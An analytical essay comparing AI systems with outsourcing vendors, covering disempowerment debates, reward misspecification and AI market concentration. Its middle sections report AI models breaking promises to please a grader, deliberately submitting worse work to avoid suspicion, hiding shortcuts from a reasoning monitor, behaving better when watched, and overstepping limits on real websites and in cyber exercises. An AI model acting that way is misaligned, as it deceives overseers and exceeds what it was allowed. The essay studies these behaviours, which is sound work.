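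People's other source of leverage is the ability to do damage. They could still secure their 20% from an AI that does not need them at all if they could destroy more than 20% of its output. Once they have neither kind of leverage, their share depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives horses as a warning. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

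The inequality has no term for the AI's capability. Mohseni explicitly assumes that more capable AI will need people less and will be harmed proportionally less by whatever they can do to it. If AI keeps creating tasks that only people can do, the first assumption fails and people keep their leverage. A manager can similarly ask how much of a single function would continue if the people involved stopped cooperating.

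### Objections and replies

Davidson offers the fullest published criticism of gradual disempowerment. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power, both of which were already familiar dangers. He argues that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them, and that governments could tax any wages AI systems earned. The people with the money would also decide what culture to buy. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

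A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replied in a comment under Davidson's post that property is safe only while a state enforces it, so relying on investments or taxes makes people depend more on the state just as the state needs them less. The commenter added that culture shapes what consumers want, and that an AI system working for an institution will serve the institution, which may not mean serving its nominal head. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is used.

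Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender elsewhere than a slow drift. The objection weakens the analogy more than the argument, because the team used the king to show that formal authority can outlast real control, however that control was lost.

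In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics pass the problem from one field to another. When they hear that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop caring, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them rely on institutions that would come to need people less at the same time. He also asks whom an aligned AI would be aligned to. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, so it is unlikely to be anyone's personal representative.

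Davidson's point about concentrated power seems the most relevant to organizations. If AI does what a company's directors want, the directors gain control, and staff, customers and perhaps small shareholders lose it. Mohseni accepts something close to this. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much the controllers care about everyone else. The two still disagree about law. Davidson expects governments to regulate and tax successfully, while Mohseni argues that someone or something must still enforce the law once people have no leverage. If the enforcer is an AI system, people depend on its alignment.

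Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to study and solve it, possibly with help from AI. This is less comforting given that Boeing had years of warning about the 787 and did not act in time. Davidson also doubts that AI could stay half-aligned for long, because millions of AI researchers would either fix the remaining faults or turn out to be too misaligned to try. When he built the strongest case he could for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that all people losing power despite aligned AI was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

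In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, so society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize for and against AI well before it can do everything, and thinks the conflict could reverse the trend or send countries down different paths. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios he examines, and it also applies to companies, where staff can strike and customers can leave. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but it may not succeed. In Mohseni's terms, resistance is a way of imposing costs, and it works only while those costs are large enough to matter.

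*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for corrections to work. If institutions do not, AI may be less of a threat than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, or the safeguards they want to preserve may already be too weak to help.

### Five factual questions

The hopeful view, the alarmed view and the view that AI is an ordinary delegate differ on facts that researchers can at least partly check. Those facts may vary by function.

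| Question | Finding that favors ordinary delegation | Finding that favors the hopeful view | Finding that favors the alarmed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI have aims of its own? | It departs from instructions about as often as vendors do, and similar controls work | It departs from instructions only when they are unclear or incomplete | It pursues other goals and hides this from the people checking it |
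| Can the customer change supplier? | Moving takes months and costs money, as it does with vendors | Moving takes days and loses little | No rival can take over, or all the rivals have the same faults |
| Can people catch errors in time? | Audits and samples catch about as much as they do with vendors | Tests and full logs catch more, and undoing mistakes is cheap | Harm spreads before anyone looks, or convincing errors pass review |
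| Who controls the model? | The customer has about as much say as a contract gives it over a vendor | The customer can fix the version, limit what it does and replace it | The provider can change or withdraw it at will, or nobody can reliably correct it |
| Does the know-how survive? | People at other firms still practice the work | AI preserves the knowledge and does not need people to check it | Experts disappear while AI still needs them |

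On the first question, the hopeful view may fail in practice even if AI has no aims of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an AI agent "has no interests of its own" but that its work can still go wrong in much the way a vendor's does. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on a misleading web page that its client would have ignored. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* agrees that a delegate can diverge from its client's wishes without self-interest. The hopeful view therefore also needs evidence that clients can write instructions good enough to prevent such failures, or can notice the failures quickly.

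Being able to change supplier matters for alignment as well as price. Mohseni's model also covers competition among AI variants, in which aligned variants survive only if misaligned ones are reliably penalized. Customers can impose part of that penalty by leaving. If they cannot leave, or cannot tell which variant is misaligned, developers and outside monitors have to impose all of it.

The most direct challenge to the view that AI is an ordinary delegate is that the organization may not control the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reviews the main economic theories of delegation and finds that they all assume the organization sets the limits on its own decisions and can revise them. A company that outsources credit checks can tell the vendor to start approving a kind of customer it used to reject. If an AI provider has built the rejection into its model and the company cannot change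 it, that assumption no longer holds. The company could still have the formal right to decide, but the model would determine which options it sees.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's expertise to a shared pasture. A firm that replaces its junior staff with AI keeps all the savings, but the loss of expertise is shared by every firm that might later have hired those people. Experienced staff can hide the loss for years, as they may have done at Boeing. Lovett presents this as a testable prediction and expects the most damage where AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn from and education cannot replace that experience. The prediction also assumes that AI will continue to need expert supervision. If AI became reliable enough to work unsupervised, organizations would no longer need experts to catch its mistakes, but they would still have nobody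 to do the work if they wanted to take it back.

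## Whether an AI system has interests of its own

A vendor aims to make money, and many of the rules of outsourcing exist to keep that motive from hurting the client. An AI system draws no pay and owns no shares. If it has nothing to gain from shortchanging a customer, many of the problems of outsourcing should disappear. Whether they do depends partly on how the profit motive causes harm and partly on how trained models behave when their customer's purpose conflicts with something else. In this comparison, an AI system has interests of its own if its behavior consistently favors something other than what the customer wants, whether or not it feels anything.

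### How a vendor gains by cutting quality

In the model that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny published in 1997, a contractor receives a fixed price and looks for ways to cut its costs. Some of these cuts also lower quality, and the contract cannot forbid them because nobody can describe the lost quality precisely enough for a court. A customer-service vendor, for example, might replace experienced staff with beginners who read from a script. It would still answer every call within the 60 seconds its contract requires, but it would solve fewer problems.

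Suppose the vendor puts effort *e* into cutting costs. In units of $10,000, this saves 8*e*, costs the vendor *e*² in its managers' time, and harms the client by 4*e*.

- The vendor keeps the savings and does not bear the harm. It maximizes 8*e* − *e*² and chooses an effort of 4. It saves $320,000 at a cost of $160,000 and does $160,000 of harm, so the two sides together gain nothing.
- Someone who counted the harm would maximize 8*e* − 4*e* − *e*² and choose an effort of 2, for a joint gain of $40,000.
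- An employee needs the employer's approval for any change and gets only part of the credit. If that credit is worth a quarter of the net benefit, the employee maximizes *e* − *e*² and chooses an effort of ½, for a joint gain of $17,500.

With these numbers the client should keep the work in-house, even though its own employee makes rather little effort to save money. If the harm were only *e*, the vendor's cuts would produce a joint gain of $120,000 and the employee's about $54,000, so outsourcing would be much better. In this model, therefore, the profit motive makes outsourcing the worse choice only where cutting costs does a lot of damage that no contract or competitor can prevent.

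An AI system that takes over the calls does not keep the 8*e*, so it does not have that reason to push the cuts too far. But a manager at the company still decides how far they go, by choosing which model to use and how many conversations a person will check. If the manager's bonus depends on the budget, and the damage appears two years later in another department's figures, the manager has much the same reason to cut too far as the vendor did.

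### What else disappears with the profit motive

Clients can also manage vendors because vendors want money. A payroll vendor that underpays 300 people may pay a penalty, lose the contract and have to explain the mistake to the next client who asks for references. Its staff know this, so they take care even in situations the contract doesn't cover. An AI system that makes the same mistake bears none of these consequences.

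In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the three conventional answers to principal-agent problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at enormous speed and scale. He gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who pays if someone gets hurt. A human trader would fill many of these gaps by thinking about lawsuits and an angry client.

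Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure, including clearer liability. Liability can restore some of the lost deterrence, because a court can fine the company that built or used a model even though it cannot usefully fine the model itself. But a vendor's employee who fears a penalty can act on that fear in a case nobody foresaw, while a penalty on an AI company changes the model's behavior only after people at the company have noticed the problem and changed the training or the controls. Liability is therefore better at preventing a repeat of an accident than at preventing the first one.

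A customer's offers or threats can affect an AI system, since models respond to their instructions and an instruction can describe a penalty. But the description works as text, and someone has to test its effect. With a vendor, the client can be fairly sure in advance that a $50,000 penalty is unwelcome.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

Removing the profit motive would matter more if an AI system otherwise pursued exactly what its customer wants. Developers try to train systems to do this, but they struggle to specify everything they want, as people do when writing contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned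 to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, think such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

| Reason for the gap | In a vendor's contract | In an AI system's training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | The contract does not mention a new payroll tax | The reward does not cover a harmful side effect |
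| Spelling it out costs too much | Lawyers stop drafting | Engineers stop refining the reward |
| Nobody can express or verify it | A court cannot measure whether staff were considerate | No known technique can teach it reliably |
| People plan to fill it later | The parties expect to renegotiate | Developers expect to revise the reward |
| An outsider will settle it | A judge interprets the contract | Some other authority supplies the missing judgment |

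Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note one difference that seems to favor AI. People arrive with their own aims, so an employer has to give them a reason to put its aims first. An AI system gets its aims from its designer and should, in principle, share them. But it gets only the aims the designer managed to express. When those differ from what people really want, the system does well by its own measure at their expense, which creates an unintended conflict of interest. They call a system in this position "weakly strategic". They reserve "strongly strategic" for a system that would resist changes to its reward or avoid being switched off, and they describe their ideas about such systems as more speculative.

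Vendors' contracts work despite their gaps because norms, and the consequences of breaking them, fill those gaps. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel guilty if she broke it. A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breakage knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to consult the norms around it, as she does. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right choice depends on the situation. The boxes might hold medical equipment that a patient urgently needs, or the vase might be sacred.

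Part of this argument is out of date. Today's language models have learned from an immense amount of human writing and could explain why the vase matters and list the exceptions. But the worker walked around the vase because she both knew the norm and had reasons to follow it. Whether a model reliably acts on norms it can describe is a separate question that researchers have begun to test.

Holmström and Milgrom's point that weak incentives can be better is also a reason to doubt that sharper targets will solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers may have to reward a self-driving car less for speed so that a weaker reward for considerate driving can have some effect.

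In economics, the most direct way to align an agent's incentives is to sell it the firm, so that it bears every cost and collects every benefit. The equivalent for AI would be to train it on everything people care about, which no developer knows how to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a partial version. For example, a social network could also train its photo-labeling system on advertising revenue and bad publicity, which would at least reflect some of the harm from a grossly offensive label.

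### Models that aim at the grader

A vendor games the target in its contract. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to that target is the grader, the automated process that scores the model's attempts at many tasks during reinforcement learning. This training makes behavior that scores well more likely.

Ordinary testing cannot easily show whether a model has learned to do what its developer intended or whatever scores well, because both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

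Two versions of each copy were trained on invented documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each version then got a coding job in which it could keep an explicit promise or break it to complete the work. The table gives the share of attempts in which each version broke the promise.

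| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Sometimes it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking the promise. This is relevant to the vase because the model could recognize the obligation and still not act on it.

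A second experiment used harmless preferences in programming style, such as double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. The training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

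Højmark and colleagues also examined gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published for anyone to run. Other researchers had trained a version of it to cheat on tests. Changing what the model took the grader to want shifted the ordinary version's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and that of the version trained to cheat by 86 points.

These figures do not show how a product would behave, because the o3 copies had no safety training and o3 is well behind current models. But Højmark and colleagues point to related behavior in newer models, including a case that Anthropic documented in a version of Claude Mythos. After obtaining the answers to a task without permission, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning, as a dishonest vendor might, that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

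If a vendor closes customers' complaints unresolved because its contract pays for closed complaints, the client can change that target because the client wrote it. An AI model was shaped by a target in its developer's training, which the customer never saw and cannot change.

Reward-seeking also complicates the idea that incentives don't affect AI. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking model might therefore behave better when it detects monitoring than when it doesn't, much as a vendor does during an audit. They also distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, though their test cannot tell the two apart. A model of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing people who could no longer affect that aim.

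### How unwanted habits spread in training

A habit can spread during training even if no grader rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level after one round of selection:

change in trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success

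Suppose a model answers in a confident tone half the time. Its confident answers are right 60% of the time and its hesitant ones 40%, and the grader checks only whether an answer is right. The covariance between confidence and correctness is 0.05 and the average success rate is 0.5, so after one round of training the share of confident answers rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Confidence increases only because it is correlated with correctness, and it may persist on questions where the model is wrong.

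*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested this in a toy system with a limited set of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and another trait. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation matched its course very closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

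Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The method measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If that is right, the broad training that makes a model useful for many functions could also make it more attentive to graders.

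Vendors also develop traits that nobody intended. A call center that promotes whoever finishes calls fastest will, after some years, have rather brusque managers. But a client can meet those managers before signing and ask for different ones. An AI provider's customer gets the same trained model as everyone else and has to test it to learn how it tends to behave.

Training can spread good habits too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that models did better on several alignment tests after reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. After 100 rounds of training, the model did better in areas the training had not covered and better resisted prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The method had much weaker effects on two other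 models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. Unlike a vendor's wish to make money, whatever an AI system has in place of interests is therefore partly under its developer's control.

### A penalty that taught silence

Developers do not always get the habit they are trying to teach. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run, while talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2%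 to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its own account would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

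A client that fines its vendor for every error the vendor reports can expect fewer reports. The vendor's staff keep quiet to avoid the fine, and an investigator can ask who knew and who benefited. The Google result doesn't require anyone to decide to keep quiet. Attempts that mentioned a shortcut scored worse, so attempts that took one without mentioning it became more common. An auditor who looks for a motive might find none and wrongly conclude that nothing went unreported.

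### Too much persistence

The vendor in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model does too little of the job, whereas AI systems sometimes do too much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In different cases, Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data and evaded limits on one of its own tools.

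IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes cases including one in which a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, notified the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Because Anthropic published examples rather than a rate, the cases cannot show whether an AI system oversteps more often than a vendor's employees do.

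In September, Anthropic described some more serious incidents that offer a stronger clue about motive. Its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. They kept trying to solve the assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. But when researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

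A builder who drives across a neighbor's garden to finish on time does comparable harm, but he does it to get paid. Claude had no payment to lose and apparently no side project to advance. It kept pursuing the assigned goal past the point where a sensible employee would have stopped. Paying the builder more for results would encourage him to do it again, and instructing an AI system more strongly to succeed might well have the same effect. Restricting access works in both cases.

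An AI system lacks a vendor's reason to cheat its customer, and there is little evidence so far of a model quietly enriching itself. But training can leave it with habits that conflict with the customer's purpose, and the customer cannot predict them by asking what the system stands to gain. Every copy of a model also has the same habits, so 40 companies that use one model for payroll share its flaws, whereas 40 different payroll vendors would have different ones.

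### The provider still wants a profit

Most AI systems come from companies that do want money, and the quality-cutting model applies to these companies almost unchanged. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee gains by using less computing on each request, and customers may find it hard to tell whether an answer is slightly worse for that reason or because the question was slightly harder. A provider that charges by the amount of text earns twice as much if its model writes twice as much as it needs to. Either practice would exploit what the customer cannot see, like the vendor that bills 90 hours for 60 hours of work. These incentives don't show that providers do either, and a provider caught doing so could lose many customers at once.

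Competition among customers can also raise the price of AI. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a provider that sells AI to firms competing with one another. When costs in the model are above a certain threshold, tougher price competition among those firms raises the price the provider charges to run the AI. Competition makes the firms' products cheaper, so they sell more and need more AI, which lets the provider charge more. Competition over quality can have the reverse effect. A company that counts on AI to cut its costs may therefore not keep the savings once its competitors have bought the same system.

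Customer data creates another conflict. A company that hands over its complaint records or contracts shows the provider how its business works, and that material could help improve a model that its rivals also use. Consultants have always carried lessons from one client to the next, but only as much as they could remember. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the data or train on it, but the customer can hardly observe whether the provider complies and has to rely on its promise, as clients ordinarily do when a vendor has hidden information.

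Providers sometimes sell products that compete with their customers'. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition law, examines how a provider could favor itself during inference, when a trained model answers requests. The provider could give a rival slower replies, a worse place in the queue or no access to certain features. Slower replies can ruin a product that has to respond immediately. Outsiders can rarely see how a provider ranks requests, and the provider can plausibly attribute unequal treatment to limited capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse.

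A second paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), turns this into a formal model in which one provider supplies developers and also competes with them through its own application. The model leaves out competition between providers, although the paper names three large ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The stated reason is that many business customers have built their data and tools around one supplier and depend on it in practice.

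Suppose a provider earns $20 a month on each of the 10,000 people who use a customer's legal-research application, and $60 on each user of its own competing product. If it slows the customer's service, 1,000 people leave the application and half of them move to the provider's product. The provider loses $20,000 a month in fees but earns $30,000 from its new users, a net gain of $10,000. If the customer responds by moving its application to another provider, however, the original provider loses $200,000 a month and gains nothing. The slowdown is therefore profitable only if the chance of the customer switching is below about 5%.

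A customer that can no longer use bonuses, penalties and reputation to influence an AI system can still use them on its provider. They work slowly, because the provider has to retrain or restrict the model before its behavior changes, and may not consider a small customer's complaint worth the effort. A customer can also threaten to leave, which doesn't depend on retraining, and *The Inference Bottleneck* finds that a provider has less reason to disadvantage customers who can switch easily.

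## Whether customers can turn to a rival AI supplier

Threatening to leave puts pressure on a supplier only if the supplier believes the threat. A company that has outsourced payroll can make a credible threat, although leaving takes months, but a town that has privatized its water hardly can. AI customers look better placed than either, since several companies sell capable models over the internet and a developer can try a new one within minutes. Handing a function to a new model is much harder than trying it, however, and a rival is of little use if it becomes unavailable at the same time as the first supplier or makes the same mistakes.

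### Two measures of concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among four suppliers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so a market split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal suppliers.

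Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. On July 20, 2026, it was 1,149, about what it would be if nine suppliers had equal shares. The largest supplier had 19% of the traffic, and every other supplier had less than 16%. By this measure, an unhappy customer has many other suppliers to choose from.

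Surveys of company spending give different results. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, questioned about 500 decision-makers at US companies. Anthropic received 40% of the companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, about what three or four equal suppliers would produce. If a single company had the remaining 12%, the index would be 2,914.

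A second investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. According to The Decoder, the executives expected OpenAI to get 53% of their 2026 spending and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Those shares give an index of 3,457.

| Data | What the shares measure | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, July 2026 | Text processed | 19% | 1,149 |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2025 | Company spending | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770 |
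| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Expected company spending | OpenAI, 53% | 3,457 |

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and each firm's survey put the company it had backed in first place. Costa therefore warns against treating either survey as the truth. The conflict of interest matters less for measuring concentration than for identifying the leader, because the three labs' combined share is 88% in one survey and 89% in the other. The index is at least 2,581 however the three labs divide an 88% share. Both firms might still want the leading labs to look dominant, so the combined figure deserves some suspicion too.

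Much of the gap between OpenRouter and the surveys arises because OpenRouter measures shares of text while the surveys measure shares of spending, and prices differ between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, when closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cost $0.23.

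By July 2026, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled only 23% of the text on OpenRouter. If open-weight models had handled all the rest, and prices had stayed at their 2025 averages, the four labs would still have received about 71% of the spending. The market can therefore look much more concentrated when measured by spending than by volume of text.

The customers and dates also differ. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so it attracts developers who want to switch, whereas many large companies buy directly from a lab or through a cloud service. The market also changed quickly between the surveys and Akimitsu's calculation. In January 2026, the four labs' closed models still had 62% of OpenRouter's traffic.

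Payment records depend less on what executives remember, though they have their own bias. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, an American company that manages other businesses' spending and employs Kharazian as chief economist. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

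Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two leaders' revenue. If a provider earned $100 million from 10,000 customers with that split, the top 100 would pay an average of $800,000 each and the other 9,900 about $2,000 each. The provider would notice if one of the top 100 threatened to leave. A small company can leave too, but it can't expect to win concessions by threatening to.

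### Many suppliers, little switching

In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 81% of companies were testing or regularly using at least three families of models, compared with 68% in mid-2025. But in Menlo's survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while two thirds had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

Costa concludes that companies add suppliers and rarely replace them, because different models are good at different things. The legal AI company Harvey originally built its product on OpenAI's models alone. When it tested other models on legal work in 2025, seven beat its original system, and three of those came from other labs. Google's Gemini was the strongest at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 was the strongest at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now sends different tasks to different labs' models.

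This explanation makes the 81% less reassuring. If a law firm drafts contracts with Gemini and prepares trials with an OpenAI model, it can't count on either to replace the other unless it has checked how well each does the other's job. Without that check, losing either supplier would stop part of its work. Some companies have deliberately made it possible to switch. JPMorgan's internal AI portal serves more than 200,000 employees and can move between outside models, and the bank's data chief said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider." Morgan Stanley, by contrast, relied heavily on OpenAI.

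The 11% doesn't prove that customers are stuck, either. According to Menlo, OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Shares could shift that far with so little switching because the market was growing very fast, and much of the new work went to a different supplier while the old work stayed where it was. This competition pushes a provider to win the next function a company hands over. It does less for a payroll system handed over two years ago, although existing customers also benefit as long as the provider offers everyone the same models at the same prices.

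Individuals switch more freely than organizations do. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used two or more, and Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs were negligible. Most respondents came from technology forums and professional networks, so they probably like trying new tools. They also had much less to move than an organization, which might have to reconnect a payroll database.

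### What it costs to move

Taboga lists what a company leaves behind or has to rebuild when it changes models: accumulated conversations and personalization, connections to other software, credentials and access rules, and the prompts and tests that staff have tuned to one model. Along with the model, a company also buys software that manages the model's work, computers to run it on, and promises about security, data and support, and a rival with an equally good model may fall short on these.

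For an important function, the largest cost of switching may well be making sure that the replacement works. A company that tested one model on 3,000 old payslips has learned nothing about the next one, which will make different mistakes. But it can repeat the test cheaply, and it can run both models on the same payslips for a month and compare the results before it decides. Few payroll vendors would agree to do a month's work just for the comparison.

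Posted prices are a poor guide to what a company would save by switching suppliers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, costs half as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on one standard set of tests it produced about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running those tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. Kimi K3 also took about twice as long to produce each token.

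Costa points out that a model with a lower price per attempt can cost more per finished task if it fails more often. Suppose one model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while another costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first costs $1.25 per finished task and the second $1.11, not counting the cost of the time spent noticing failures.

Some companies do switch suppliers when the savings are large. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and saved several million dollars.

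Average prices have fallen so far. If hold-up were widespread, we would expect customers to pay more once they had built their work around a provider. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March, and Kharazian found a further fall of 21% over the month to October. Part of the decline comes from customers choosing cheaper models, which can lower the average even if no provider cuts its prices. Fortune also reported that the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Still, a customer that can move its simpler work to a cheaper model is not very locked in.

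### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models have given customers more choice than they had even at the start of 2026. Taboga's estimates of weekly traffic on OpenRouter show how fast this happened.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four leading US labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
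| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell sharply in six months, but their traffic nearly tripled. These figures are more consistent with new, cheap uses going to open-weight models than with existing customers leaving. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July.

Any company with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, so a customer unhappy with one host's prices or reliability can move to another and keep the same model. Its prompts still work and its old test results still apply. By contrast, a client that moves its payroll to a new outsourcing firm cannot take all the old firm's staff along. Competition among hosts also keeps the price close to the cost of the computing. A customer that has the machines and specialists can run the model itself.

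Many large customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, have reasons to hesitate to switch. They need to know where their data goes and want a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a file of model parameters provides neither. Chinese providers raise an additional concern because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with state intelligence. That concern is much weaker when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines or buys access through an American host, though the model may still avoid subjects its developer chose to exclude.

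A rival supplier can also run out of capacity. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. If a provider failed, its customers would all look for replacements at once, so a shortage would be most likely when they most needed another supplier.

### How switching costs affect quality

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain why a customer's ability to leave affects more than price. In their model, a provider decides how much effort to put into fixing faults, and a customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The evidence from monitoring is of little use to a customer that can't respond by demanding compensation or going elsewhere. A customer for whom leaving is expensive therefore monitors less. Fewer faults come to light, so the provider expects fewer penalties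 and fixes less.

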